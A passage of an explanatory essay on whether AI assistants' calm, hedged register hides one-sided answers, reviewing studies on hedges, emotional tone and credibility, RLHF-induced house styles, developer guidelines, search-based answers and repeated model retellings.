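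This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69 percent of the hedges were on errors. But about 64 percent of the AI's moves in these puzzles were wrong anyway, so placing hedges at random would have done almost as well. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57 to 41 percent, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.22). Acceptance of the hedged right moves fell from 87 to 49 percent, but the researchers report no separate test of this large drop.

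Acceptance of the errors that this system failed to flag rose from 56 to 62 percent. If the rise is real, it is a serious drawback, because it would mean that people who get used to hedges take their absence as a sign of safety. But the evidence for it is weak. Poelitz and colleagues report no separate test for the rise, and say that none of the differences between this version and the one with descriptions alone were significant. In the version with perfectly targeted hedges, acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge instead fell from 51 to 37 percent, although people had better reason there to treat a missing hedge as reassuring.

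The researchers found that people who saw poorly targeted hedges were significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw perfectly targeted hedges, but not significantly worse than people who saw no hedges. Their conclusion that poorly targeted hedges "can do more harm than good" is therefore stronger than their data support. Participants also judged recordings rather than working with the AI themselves, so they couldn't learn from experience how far to trust it.

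The results without hedges are at least as relevant to one-sided answers. A precise description of the piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, and seeing the board cut it by 48, although the AI sounded about as confident as before. People could discount a confident tone once they had a way to check the moves.

### Informative and routine hedges

A hedge is *informative* if it varies with the evidence and *routine* if it doesn't. A "may" before every claim, like a calm tone in every text, tells readers nothing about which ones to doubt. We can measure the difference by comparing how often hedges appear on wrong and right claims:

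$$\frac{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{claim is wrong})}{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{claim is right})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the hedge is routine. Poelitz and colleagues also tested what would happen if newer models hedged whenever their uncertainty was above its median. With GPT-5.5, this rule would catch 68 percent of the wrong moves but also flag 41 percent of the right ones, a ratio of about 1.7. The hedge would be useful but far from a reliable warning, since someone who saw it could raise their estimate that the move was wrong only from 33 to 45 percent.

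Readers also have to understand the hedge as intended. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, note that different people link the same phrase to different probabilities. One reader may take "probably" to mean 60 percent and another 90. They therefore represent each phrase by a range of probabilities. Their method estimates how confident an answer sounds and adjusts that level to how often such answers turn out right. It then finds hedges that convey the new level and has a model rewrite the answer with them.

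The method improved the match between expressed confidence and accuracy by up to 58 percent on three question-answering tests. But language models rated how confident the answers sounded, so the method still needs testing on people.

Without such methods, a model's wording can depend on things other than the evidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies of this. In a 2023 study, models reported an average confidence of 94 percent whether their explanations were good or bad. In a 2025 study, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the user sounded anxious.

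Standing warnings are the most routine kind of hedge. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared people who saw warnings about using language models for health information with people who saw none. The warnings lowered trust in the models on every measure, but both groups were about equally confident in their decisions about when to rely on a model (*p* = 0.227). Those decisions may still have improved, since confidence is not the same as accuracy.

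### A hedge does not reveal an omission

Even an informative hedge applies only to the claim it is attached to. Readers can tell from "This may reduce costs" that the saving is uncertain, but not that the answer is incomplete. For that, they need a statement such as "I have not covered the arguments against." An assistant can hedge every claim accurately and still leave out one side's entire case.

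Here is the calm, one-sided answer about electric buses with more hedges:

> Electric buses may use energy more efficiently than diesel buses. They are likely to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, and they could lower people's exposure to diesel exhaust. The best choice may depend on local conditions.

And here it is with a disclosure instead:

> Electric buses use energy more efficiently than diesel buses, reduce greenhouse gas emissions and lower people's exposure to diesel exhaust. I have not covered their price, their performance in cold weather or the electrical upgrades they need.

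The first answer hedges every sentence and mentions no drawback. It is also less accurate than the original, because the evidence that electric buses use less energy is strong. The second has no hedges but is still one-sided, since it gives three facts in favour and none against. Even so, a transit manager in Ithaca would know what to ask next. A test that rewarded hedging would score the first answer higher.

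Readers need such disclosures because they often miss gaps on their own. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people reported an error in 69.0 percent of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4 percent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5 percent of the sound explanations, so a missing step raised the rate by only about 24 percentage points. A confident tone had the most effect when a step was missing, which suggests that wording matters most when the text contains nothing visibly wrong.

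These omissions were gaps in an argument, and some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. A missing opposing case could be even harder to spot, because each argument in a one-sided answer can be complete. Asking another model to check doesn't easily solve this, because when Park and colleagues told models to look specifically for omissions, the models found 90 percent of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

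Disclosures can become routine too. If an assistant ended every answer with "this is not a complete overview", the sentence would always be true but wouldn't help readers tell a harmless omission from a serious one. All four original bus answers say the choice depends on local conditions, so that line can't help a reader tell the balanced answers from the one-sided ones. A useful disclosure appears when something important is missing and specifies what it is. To write one, an assistant has to know what it left out, and if it knows the price is missing, it could usually give the price instead.

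## Why an even tone is taken for objectivity

Readers use hedges to judge how sure a writer is, and emotional wording to judge how much the writer wants one side to win. They tend to think less of experts who show such a preference. When researchers add anger or enthusiasm to a message without changing its facts, people often trust it less. This is the most direct evidence that a calm tone adds credibility, although nearly all of it concerns human speakers.

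### Insults, enthusiasm and praise

In a 2019 experiment by the psychologists Lars König and Regina Jucks, people watched a scientific debate on video. A scientist criticised "a series of methodological mistakes" in the neutral version and called the mistakes "really dumb" in the aggressive one. Viewers found the aggressive scientist less competent, sincere, benevolent and likable, and the information less credible.

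In *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* (2019), König and Jucks showed 270 German students a forum post in which a man explained how brain scans work and described a study that combined them with AI. The enthusiastic version added remarks such as "I think this result is simply groundbreaking!" to the same facts. Students rated its information about half a standard deviation less credible and thought its author much more manipulative, although König and Jucks had expected the opposite. Enthusiasm also lowered ratings of the man's integrity and benevolence when he introduced himself as a university scientist, but not when he introduced himself as an industry lobbyist, perhaps because people expect lobbyists to be excited.

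In *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* (2020), König and Jucks had 242 students read a reply to a mother who wanted to know whether an ADHD drug worked. The reply said that earlier studies had contradicted each other, often because of methodological mistakes, and then relied on a single favourable study. One version added eight expressions of praise for that study, such as "magnificent" and "first-class", which made the reply less credible. The neutral version was also one-sided, so calm wording made a one-sided text more credible than praise did, as the argument about assistants requires. But the experiment had no two-sided reply for comparison, so it can't show whether calm wording hides one-sidedness.

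The praise also changed more than the tone, because calling a statistical analysis "first-class" is a claim, and readers may reasonably distrust someone who makes it without support. Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*. They gave 222 trainee teachers a newspaper article about two researchers who disagreed over a fictional vocabulary program. The article had two versions, which contained the same arguments and differed only in how they described the researchers' way of speaking, for example "Völkel replied" or "Völkel retorted aggressively".

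The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales, with the neutral version first in each pair:

| Rating | Enthusiasm | Praise | Uncivil debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the information | 5.11 / 4.48 | 3.75 / 3.24 | not reported |
| How manipulative the author seems | 2.70 / 3.85 | 4.18 / 4.93 | not reported |
| Expertise | 5.44 / 4.90 | 4.45 / 4.23 (not significant) | 5.06 / 4.79 |
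| Integrity | 4.67 / 4.42 | 4.00 / 3.51 | 4.76 / 4.05 |
| Benevolence | 4.40 / 4.10 | 3.68 / 3.31 | 4.77 / 4.05 |

In each experiment, the largest effect was on how manipulative or benevolent someone seemed, not on how expert they seemed. It is sensible to suspect the motives of someone who sounds heated, but that doesn't help readers notice when a calm writer leaves things out.

Tone made little difference to opinions on the subject itself. The trainee teachers' support for the vocabulary program averaged 63.0 out of 100 after the neutral article and 62.2 after the uncivil one. Students in the drug experiment agreed with the author's conclusion about equally whichever version they read. A calm tone can therefore make readers trust a source more without making its conclusion more convincing, at least after one short text.

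These results come from a narrow base. Jucks co-authored all four studies, and the three in the table used German students. König and Jucks suggest that Americans, who are more used to emotional public debate, might react differently.

### When emotion does little harm, or helps

Larger studies of climate scientists have found weaker effects. In *Emotional researchers or emotional audiences* (2023), a nationally representative sample of 2,046 people trusted information less when it came from researchers described as angry rather than sad or unemotional, but the effect was very small and did not reappear in a second study with 1,219 people. Respondents' own feelings about the climate mattered far more. *Narratives of Hope and Concern* (2025) reports an experiment with 882 Americans in which emotional language and personal stories did not significantly reduce climate scientists' credibility.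 Credibility rose when the emotion matched the story.

Bluntness can also make people seem more honest. *Appearing credible* (Rassin and van Heijden, 2005) found that people tended to regard swearing as a sign of deceit when asked about it in general, but believed fictitious testimony from a suspect or a victim more when it contained swearwords. Smithsonian Magazine describes an experiment in which 88 students watched a speech in favour of lower tuition fees. Adding one "damn" made the speaker seem more intense but no less credible. The students already sympathised with the message, though, so they had little reason to look for faults. König and Jucks mention a podcast study in which listeners trusted an enthusiastic host more than a neutral one.

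A likely explanation for these differences is that people judge tone by what they expect from the speaker. They expect a podcast host to be lively, but a crime victim who speaks in a flat tone may seem rehearsed. Scientists are expected to be detached, and König and Jucks think this is why enthusiasm hurt the scientist more than the lobbyist. *Does being a jerk work* (Yuan, Besley and Lou, 2018) also considers broken expectations as a possible reason for readers' reactions to aggressive science blogs. If so, how much an assistant gains from a calm tone depends on what its users expect. Someone who wants a reference work will probably prefer calm answers, but someone who wants a friend may not.

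People can also judge an emotional source less favorably than a calm one. In *Emotions on Our Screens*, Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov (2026) showed 1,200 people a television news item about a mother who supported or opposed teaching climate change in schools. In some versions, she said that thinking about the issue made her cry. Even people who shared her position rated her reaction as less appropriate in those versions, by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

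In another of their experiments, 1,000 people judged the journalist instead. Quoting a teacher who was overwhelmed by fear or sadness about the climate, rather than a calmer version of her, made no detectable difference to the journalist's credibility. So a writer may be able to quote emotional statements without losing credibility.

### Objectivity as a procedure

Quotation is one of the habits that the sociologist Gaye Tuchman described in *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), a study of newspaper journalists. Reporters work to deadlines and risk libel suits and reprimands from their bosses. They can't prove that every story is true and fair, but they can show that they followed accepted procedures. They quote other people instead of giving their own opinions, present conflicting claims, put the most important facts first and keep news apart from comment. Tuchman argued that these procedures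 protect the writer, who can answer a complaint by pointing to the quotation marks.

Such procedures mostly concern a story's form. When Tuchman's reporters had to defend a story's content, they could appeal only to their "news judgment". This is the basis for the criticism that an impersonal voice hides choices. Someone decided whom to quote, which numbers to print and which fact to put first, but leaving out the "I" makes it look as if nobody did.

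*Journalistic objectivity*, a University of Vermont course outline, points out that reporters who stick to easily checked facts can list the types of fighter plane in a battle but can't settle whether Saddam Hussein has weapons of mass destruction. Their story can get every detail about the planes right and still miss the most important question. It also notes that neutrality may or may not be fair.

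The writer of the calm, one-sided answer about electric buses could likewise defend every line against a charge of bias, but not the choice to mention exhaust and leave out price.

The objective style has a good defence, however. According to Streckfuss (1990), a historian of the idea, its advocates in the 1920s wanted journalists to adopt something like the scientific method because they did not believe that people could be objective. On this view, objectivity is a way of working, and the even tone is a by-product. A reporter who has to telephone the other side, check the numbers and remove her own opinions will probably write a calmer story than one who doesn't, so her restraint is evidence of care.

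The procedures can also affect content. An editor who insisted on including conflicting claims would send the one-sided bus answer back. The procedures work less well when a story has more than two sides, or when the reporter picks a weak spokesperson for one side.

Like other signals, a restrained tone is evidence of care only as long as careful writers find it easier to produce than careless writers do, so its critics and defenders can both be right.

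### What readers may mean by "fair"

Research on news credibility suggests that if we asked readers how fair or complete a text is, to find out whether its calm wording hides omissions, their answers would be hard to interpret. Meyer (1988) and Yale and colleagues (2015) both found that ratings of qualities such as accuracy, fairness, completeness and objectivity move together, as if they all measured one thing. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies, and its own ratings of AI political answers also correlate strongly.

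Researchers detect this with *factor analysis*, a method that looks for a small number of hidden variables behind many correlated ratings. With one hidden variable, or factor, the simplest version is

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *r* is reader *i*'s rating of quality *j*, *g* is the reader's general impression, *λ* (the *loading*) is how strongly that quality reflects the impression, and *e* is everything else. If all ratings are standardised, fairness and completeness both have a loading of 0.9, and nothing else links them, they will correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The general impression will account for 81 percent of the variation in each rating, and the remaining 19 percent will include random error and any separate judgement about what the text left out.

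Yale and colleagues tested an existing questionnaire and found that its supposedly separate dimensions of credibility overlapped too much to count as distinct. They kept the dimensions but added a general factor above them to explain the overlap.

This makes fairness ratings of assistants' answers hard to interpret. If a transit manager rates the calm, one-sided bus answer six out of seven for fairness, she may have considered which arguments it should contain and decided they were all there, or she may simply have liked it. A calm tone that made her like it more would also raise her fairness rating, even if she never thought about what the answer left out.

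Fairness ratings can still be useful, because correlations across readers don't show how ratings would change if the text did. People who generally trust a newspaper may give it high marks for everything, and still lower their marks for completeness when an article leaves out the mayor's reply. Readers also make some distinctions. In the experiments on tone, heated wording affected views of people's motives more than views of their expertise, a difference that a single general impression does not easily explain.

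There is also some evidence that readers reward balance when they can see it. Mayweg-Paus and Jucks (2017), in *Conflicting evidence or conflicting opinions*, had 150 students read a discussion between two experts about children's use of computers. The experts made a better impression when each gave arguments for and against than when each defended one side. But even in the one-sided version, the students read both cases, whereas an assistant's users usually have no second expert to supply the arguments it leaves out.

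König and Jucks's results support the claim that a neutral tone makes a post seem more credible, but do not show that readers found the neutral posts more balanced. Readers rated how accurate, authentic and believable each text was, using a scale adapted from *Measuring message credibility*. A one-sided text in which every sentence is true could deserve full marks on all three. The other scales measured the author's perceived character and competence.

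### Do people presume that machines are objective?

An assistant might seem objective, whatever its wording, because it is a machine. The *machine heuristic* is the belief that machines are more objective than people because they follow rules and have no feelings or interests of their own. Readers who hold this belief may trust a chatbot's answer more than the same answer from a person.

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in Germany. In February 2024, they showed 1,059 people the same text about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to a chatbot called ChatAI or to a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". They expected people to rate the chatbot higher, but people rated the scientist higher. On seven-point scales, trust in the source averaged 5.64 for the scientist and 5.11 for the chatbot, and credibility averaged 5.38 and 4.96. People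 also thought the scientist was more objective.

This result counts against the machine heuristic, at least in its simple form. But the test was demanding, because a professor is about the most trusted human source the researchers could have chosen. A chatbot might still seem more objective than a lobbyist or a newspaper columnist. Sunscreen is also fairly uncontroversial, so readers had little reason to worry about a human author's politics. Most participants had negative or undecided attitudes towards chatbots, and those attitudes may have changed since.

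Greussing and colleagues conclude that perceived objectivity explains why people trusted the scientist more. But readers rated both objectivity and credibility after seeing the same text, and the two ratings were very closely related (standardised coefficient 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match). A better general impression of the scientist could explain the result just as well.

The researchers also varied how the text appeared. Some people saw it all at once under structured headings, and others saw the same information appear gradually as a chat, with typing indicators. The chat seemed more objective, whether it came from the scientist or the machine. Greussing and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They suggest that a quick reply may seem to leave less time for writing something misleading, which would be a poor reason to trust a chatbot.

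In an earlier experiment with 508 people, the researchers tested whether a warning that ChatAI's data sources were unknown would make it seem less objective. The effect was smaller than the minimum they had set in advance as meaningful, and the warning had no significant effect on trust or credibility. More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered the warning, but excluding them did not change the result.

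People's existing attitudes mattered much more. People who liked chatbots or used them often rated ChatAI as more objective. The experiment can't show whether using chatbots makes them seem objective or whether people who already see them as objective use them more.

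## How AI assistants come to share one register, and what it leaves out

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The result, called a *base model*, can continue a sermon, an advert or a furious blog post in the same style. The calm voice that assistants share comes from further training, in which developers reward answers that people prefer and that fit the company's written guidelines. This training can make the wording of answers more uniform without making their content more complete.

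### How a mild preference becomes a house style

In the best-known method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a *reward model* to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula turns the scores of answers A and B into the chance that a person will prefer A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

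If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If A leads by one point, it is 73 percent.

Next, the developers adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. In the ideal case, the probability of giving answer *y* changes like this:

$$p_{\text{after}}(y) \propto p_{\text{before}}(y) \cdot e^{\,r_y/\beta}$$

Here *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with direct preference optimisation, a shortcut to the same goal without a reward model, as Tam explains.

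Suppose a base model answers questions about electric buses calmly 30 percent of the time and heatedly 70 percent of the time. People prefer the calm answer in 73 percent of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of one point. If *β* is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a calm answer by *e*⁴, or about 55, which raises the share of calm answers to 96 percent. The trained model gives a heated answer only 4 percent of the time, even though people preferred one in 27 percent of comparisons.

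If the people comparing answers have never heard of the electrical upgrades and don't notice that the price is missing, they choose one-sided answers as often as two-sided ones. Both kinds then get the same score, and training doesn't change the share of one-sided answers. If people slightly prefer the one-sided answer because it is easier to follow, then by the same arithmetic, training makes it much more common.

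These numbers are invented, and raters who know the subject could have the opposite effect. But this kind of training acts only on differences that affect raters' choices, and raters notice a sneer more easily than a missing fact. They may well prefer the calm answer, since students in König and Jucks's study found neutral posts more credible than enthusiastic ones.

Companies also treat the register as a product feature and keep adjusting it after release. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a February update made one ChatGPT model "more measured and grounded in tone". In March, an update to its successor reduced "caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", which OpenAI attributed to user feedback. In May, another update reduced long answers and bullet points. Users can also change the style themselves, including how warm the assistant sounds and how many emojis it uses. In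 these notes, OpenAI describes its own product without providing measurements, and it doesn't mention whether any of the three updates made answers to disputed questions more complete.

### What the developers' guidelines ask for

The written guidelines cover content as well as tone. OpenAI publishes its guidelines as the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to take an objective point of view by default. On sensitive topics, the assistant should "avoid subjective terms" unless it is quoting or citing someone. On content, it should make the best case for every significant view and give each one space in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". It must also not steer users towards an agenda of its own, and OpenAI counts "selective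 emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. OpenAI has since updated the document, including in August 2026, but its summaries of the updates mention no change to these rules.

OpenAI doesn't want its assistant to be neutral on everything. On factual questions, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, and if someone asks whether slavery should be legal, it should clearly say that slavery is wrong. Users can generally get a one-sided essay if they ask for one. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can also set a viewpoint, but where users expect objectivity, especially in ChatGPT itself, outside companies may not introduce "biases or omissions" that could keep people from forming informed opinions.

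In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions as well as to use neutral wording, and rules out false balance.

The calm, one-sided bus answer would therefore break both companies' rules. But training can enforce a rule only as well as the people or models judging the answers apply it, and even OpenAI's examples sometimes put tone first. In one, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. The answer OpenAI marks as a violation gives three reasons for adopting, under tidy headings, and none for going to a breeder. In its comment, OpenAI criticises the answer's "overly moralistic tone", which might alienate people with valid reasons for choosing a breeder. Someone who followed that comment could make the answer less preachy and still leave out what a breeder offers, such as a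 known health history.

Another example asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The answer that OpenAI approves gives arguments on both sides, including that higher taxes "can generate significant revenue" and "could discourage investment". It isn't one-sided, but it gives no figures or sources and doesn't indicate how large or likely either effect is. Under OpenAI's rule, the attention each view gets should depend on the evidence for it. Because the answer contains no evidence, a reader can't tell whether it follows that rule.

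OpenAI has also compared the rules in its Model Spec with people's preferences. People ranked four answers to each prompt, and a language model ranked the same four according to the rules. But OpenAI had already trained that model on human preference data, and thinks this probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. If raters prefer a calm answer to a complete one, a model trained on their choices may also favor the calm answer when it applies the rules.

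### From advocacy to lists of perspectives

Tam compared how Llama 3.1 8B continued 84 opening phrases before and after this training. The base model often continued them as an advocate would. Given "The ACLU fights for", it wrote about what "we" do, as if it belonged to that civil-liberties group. It also wrote that access to abortion should be "a right, not a privilege". The trained model described the ACLU from the outside and listed the issues it works on. It called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and began to set out arguments for and against, and it called the best way to cook a steak "a matter of personal preference".

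To measure the change, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. She recorded the trained model's internal activity for each tweet, as a list of 4,096 numbers, and found the direction that best separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The partisan score *s* of any text is the position of its activity *h* along that direction *ω*:

$$s = h \cdot \omega$$

Positive scores are on the Republican side. The method separated the tweets well, scoring a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94 percent of the time.

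The base model's scores for the 84 phrases ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, a spread of 1.753. The trained model's scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, a spread of about 0.4. The standard deviation, which depends less on one or two extreme phrases, also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07.

The narrowing is real but hard to interpret politically. Because Tam found the direction in the trained model, she warns against treating the base model's scores as partisan. The trained model's scores are puzzling too. Almost all were slightly Republican, averaging 0.169, but Tam saw no such lean in the answers. She traced 68 percent of that average to a constant that reflects the congressional tweets and is the same for every phrase.

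Most of the rest came from one component of the model's activity that seems to represent a formal style, with numbered points, sources and statistics. Of the 20 tweets Tam used to identify it, 18 came from Republicans. This component contributed more than any other to the score for every phrase except the one about steak. That is some evidence of a single register across many subjects, although it depends on Tam's reading of what those tweets had in common.

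Her evidence that the answers were balanced is weaker, because she describes no procedure for rating them, no outside raters and no list of arguments each answer should have contained. The excerpts she prints also vary. The abortion answer includes a promise to give both sides, but the answer about diversity programmes in the federal government describes what the programmes "are designed to promote", as their supporters would, and the printed part contains no criticism.

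A list of perspectives can include one side's best arguments and the other side's worst, so an answer that includes one may still be one-sided. Tam's study is good evidence that training made this model calmer, but only weak evidence that its answers weren't one-sided.

It also covers only one small model. Companies don't all want the same voice, and Tam cites Grok as a model whose developer designed it to have a distinctive editorial voice. Training also doesn't erase what a model has absorbed about partisan positions, since researchers can still make a trained model write partisan text by manipulating its internal activity.

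### Fewer hedges when answers draw on the web

Many assistants now search the web before answering, and this changes the register again. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search. They also collected Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with some search results, which appeared for 58 percent of the queries. They then counted how often each system used words from several categories:

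| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Certainty words ("always", "never") | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Positive emotion words | 4.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Average answer length (words) | 87 | 140 | 83 |
| Average sentence length (words) | 16.3 | 18.0 | 11.4 |

The share of tentative words fell by 40 percent when GPT-4o-mini could search. It was 60 percent lower in AI Overviews than in GPT-4o-mini without search, but AI Overviews is another company's system, so search may not explain the difference. Certainty words also became rarer, but by less, so the balance between the two shifted towards certainty.

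Answer length may explain much of the 40 percent drop in the share of tentative words. Multiplying the average share by the average length gives about two tentative words per answer, both with and without search. The model may have kept its hedges and added unhedged material around them.

Fewer hedges may also be appropriate, since a model that has just found the date of a battle in an encyclopedia has less reason to write "perhaps". Huang and colleagues suggest that search-based answers are more assertive than their sources justify, but they did not check whether the answers were correct or test how readers reacted. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, plain answers changed people's beliefs more than hedged ones, so a drop in hedging could make answers more persuasive whether or not they are well supported.

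Assistants can apparently share a mild tone without sounding identical. AI Overviews used shorter sentences, shorter words and a less formal style than GPT-4o-mini with search. Yet all three versions averaged 0.09 or 0.10 on an automatic measure of sentiment that runs from −1 to 1.

For 1,100 queries per system, Huang and colleagues also split each answer into single factual statements and used a language model to estimate how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 percentage points lower for support than the average page cited for the same answer, and forums and social media scored 22.1 points lower. For GPT-4o-mini with search, the effect of negative tone was small and not significant.

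If the Google result is right, a preference for calm sources can cause answers to leave out complaints, because people who complain often sound annoyed. An answer might cite an angry page about buses that break down in winter but use almost nothing from it. Readers who saw the citation could reasonably assume that the answer had taken the complaint into account. However, nobody checked the automated estimates by hand, and a page can deserve little weight because it is poor or repeats what other pages say.

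### A hundred retellings

An answer based on a web search is usually a rewrite of other people's text. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied what happens when models rewrite a text repeatedly, as in the game of telephone. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to pass on "the important parts" to the next AI agent, a fresh copy of the same model. After 100 relays, they told the model to share the result with a human reader. They ran 100 of these chains for each text. If the model has a preferred register, texts that start out very different should end up alike.

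Repeated relaying evened out how certain a text sounded. The researchers wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but different degrees of confidence. The wording ranged from "speculative" in the most cautious version to "mathematical fact" in the boldest. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions scored between 2.4 and 7.2 for assertiveness. After 100 relays, all ten were close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and the lowest had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60.

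Ghafouri and Ferrara worry that retelling erases useful differences in certainty. But all ten versions had the same facts, so one level of confidence ought to suit them all. To show that retelling makes hedges less informative, they would have needed texts whose evidence varied in strength.

Their experiment with a news article is better evidence that hedges get lost. The researchers tracked 26 details in a 195-word article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. The city's name survived in every chain. Hedges, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one relay. By the end, the text was about 50 words long and contained an average of 8.8 details. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 relays.

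Retelling also muted emotion, especially strong emotion. The researchers wrote five versions of a social media post about a new job, and a language model rated their emotional intensity from 1 to 7. After retelling, the rating fell from 6.75 to 3.65 for the most intense version, from 5.05 to 1.50 for the next, and only from 4.02 to 3.17 for the middle one.

In another set of posts, each with a different emotion, disgust was still the main emotion in only 4 percent of the final relays, compared with 94 percent for anger and 96 percent for anxiety. But when the model then rewrote the posts for a human reader, anger fell to 59 percent and anxiety to 27 percent, and most of the other posts sounded hopeful. Assistants usually write for human readers, so this one rewrite may be closer to everyday use than the hundred relays before it.

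After 100 relays, a text about data privacy was more orderly and contained less disagreement. The original presented three perspectives: the benefits of giving organisations wide access to data, the risk of misuse, and the effect on public trust. In the final texts, an average of only 0.91 of these three perspectives remained. The original also stated that every approach has drawbacks, but only 59 percent of the final texts mentioned any trade-off. Where the original had attributed views to people ("one perspective emphasizes"), the final texts more often presented a "framework" or a set of "pillars", sometimes as a numbered list.

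The count of perspectives is rough, because the researchers counted one as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared, which could miss a good paraphrase. Still, the loss is large. In JANUS, by contrast, models that wrote a single answer from six given facts almost never dropped the inconvenient ones. Each relay repeats the instruction to pass on the important parts, which encourages cuts.

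The cuts did not consistently favour one political side. The researchers wrote one text about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and another about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each contained two arguments for and two against, and the researchers tracked eight key ideas per argument. On average, 19 percent of the ideas in favour and 20 percent of those against remained. Individual texts can still be one-sided, though, since one chain can lose the case for a policy while another loses the case against it.

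The final texts kept 25 percent of the ideas from arguments that readily occur to people and seem relevant to them, but only 14 percent of those from less obvious arguments. For example, the model kept 34 percent of the ideas in the argument that denser housing reduces emissions when it relayed that argument alone, but 14 percent when the text also included the other three arguments. If the same happened to a text about electric buses, it might keep the price but lose the electrical upgrades. Readers would then miss the points they were least likely to think of themselves.

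### How readers rated the retold texts

For each experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara had about 200 people read either the original texts or the versions rewritten for human readers after 100 relays. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales:

| Text | Rating | Original | Retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeteners, cautious version | Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Sweeteners, cautious version | Appropriately confident | 3.72 | 4.74 |
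| Sweeteners, bold version | Credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Sweeteners, bold version | Appropriately confident | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Data privacy | Presents multiple perspectives fairly | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Controversial speaker | Presents both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Personal post, mild emotion | Feels genuine | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Personal post, strong emotion | Feels genuine | 6.02 | 4.74 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that retelling makes texts seem more authoritative while it removes substance. However, their experiments found the gains in credibility and the losses in balance in different texts. The researchers did not test whether the sweetener texts were balanced or whether the privacy and speaker texts were credible. The results therefore fit the suspicion that calm wording can hide one-sided answers only in part, because they can't show that any one text became both more credible and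 less balanced.

The rise in credibility doesn't isolate the effect of tone either, because retelling can change a text's content as well as its wording. The researchers had also deliberately exaggerated the caution or confidence of the originals, with phrases ranging from "merely hypothetical" to "biological certainty". Readers rated both originals below the midpoint of the credibility scale, and a competent human editor might have improved them just as much. A sweetener text in ordinary prose would have been a fairer comparison.

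Greater credibility also didn't make people more willing to use sweeteners. Their willingness stayed at 3.33 for the bold version and fell from 2.93 to 2.53 for the cautious one, a drop that could be due to chance. Tone had similarly little effect on opinions about the drug and the vocabulary program in the German experiments. For personal posts, readers found the muted version less genuine.

The fairness ratings are evidence against the suspicion. Each person read only one version of the privacy or speaker text, so readers of the retold version had no fuller text to compare it with. They still rated it one or two points less fair than readers of the original did. People who read the retold news article also seemed to notice that it lacked detail. They answered 42 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 81 percent for the original, and rated the information as less sufficient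 (2.86, against 3.49 for the original).

Readers of the retold article could not have known exactly what was missing. Of these readers, 88 percent knew how many residents supported the renovation, but only 1 percent could identify the councilman who opposed it. The cuts didn't all favour the plan, since only 2 percent knew how many jobs it would create. Support for the plan did not differ significantly between readers of the two versions.

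It is also unclear why the retold debate texts seemed less fair. The original privacy text signaled its balance with phrases such as "a second perspective" and a closing paragraph about trade-offs. Retelling removed many of these signals along with the perspectives themselves, and readers may have been reacting to either loss. Assistants often keep the signals, as in Tam's abortion example, so readers might be less likely to notice when an assistant's answer is one-sided.

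On average, readers leaned towards agreeing that the retold privacy text presented multiple perspectives fairly, rating it 4.85, which is above the middle of the scale. Yet the average text at the end of a chain contained fewer than one of the original three perspectives.

Most answers go through far fewer than a hundred relays, and here a single model did all the rewriting with a single instruction. Some of the damage appeared early, such as the loss of hedges after one relay. But the readers saw only texts from the end of the chain, so their ratings can't show whether people would notice what is lost in one or two rewrites.

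## Whether one-sided answers pass as balanced

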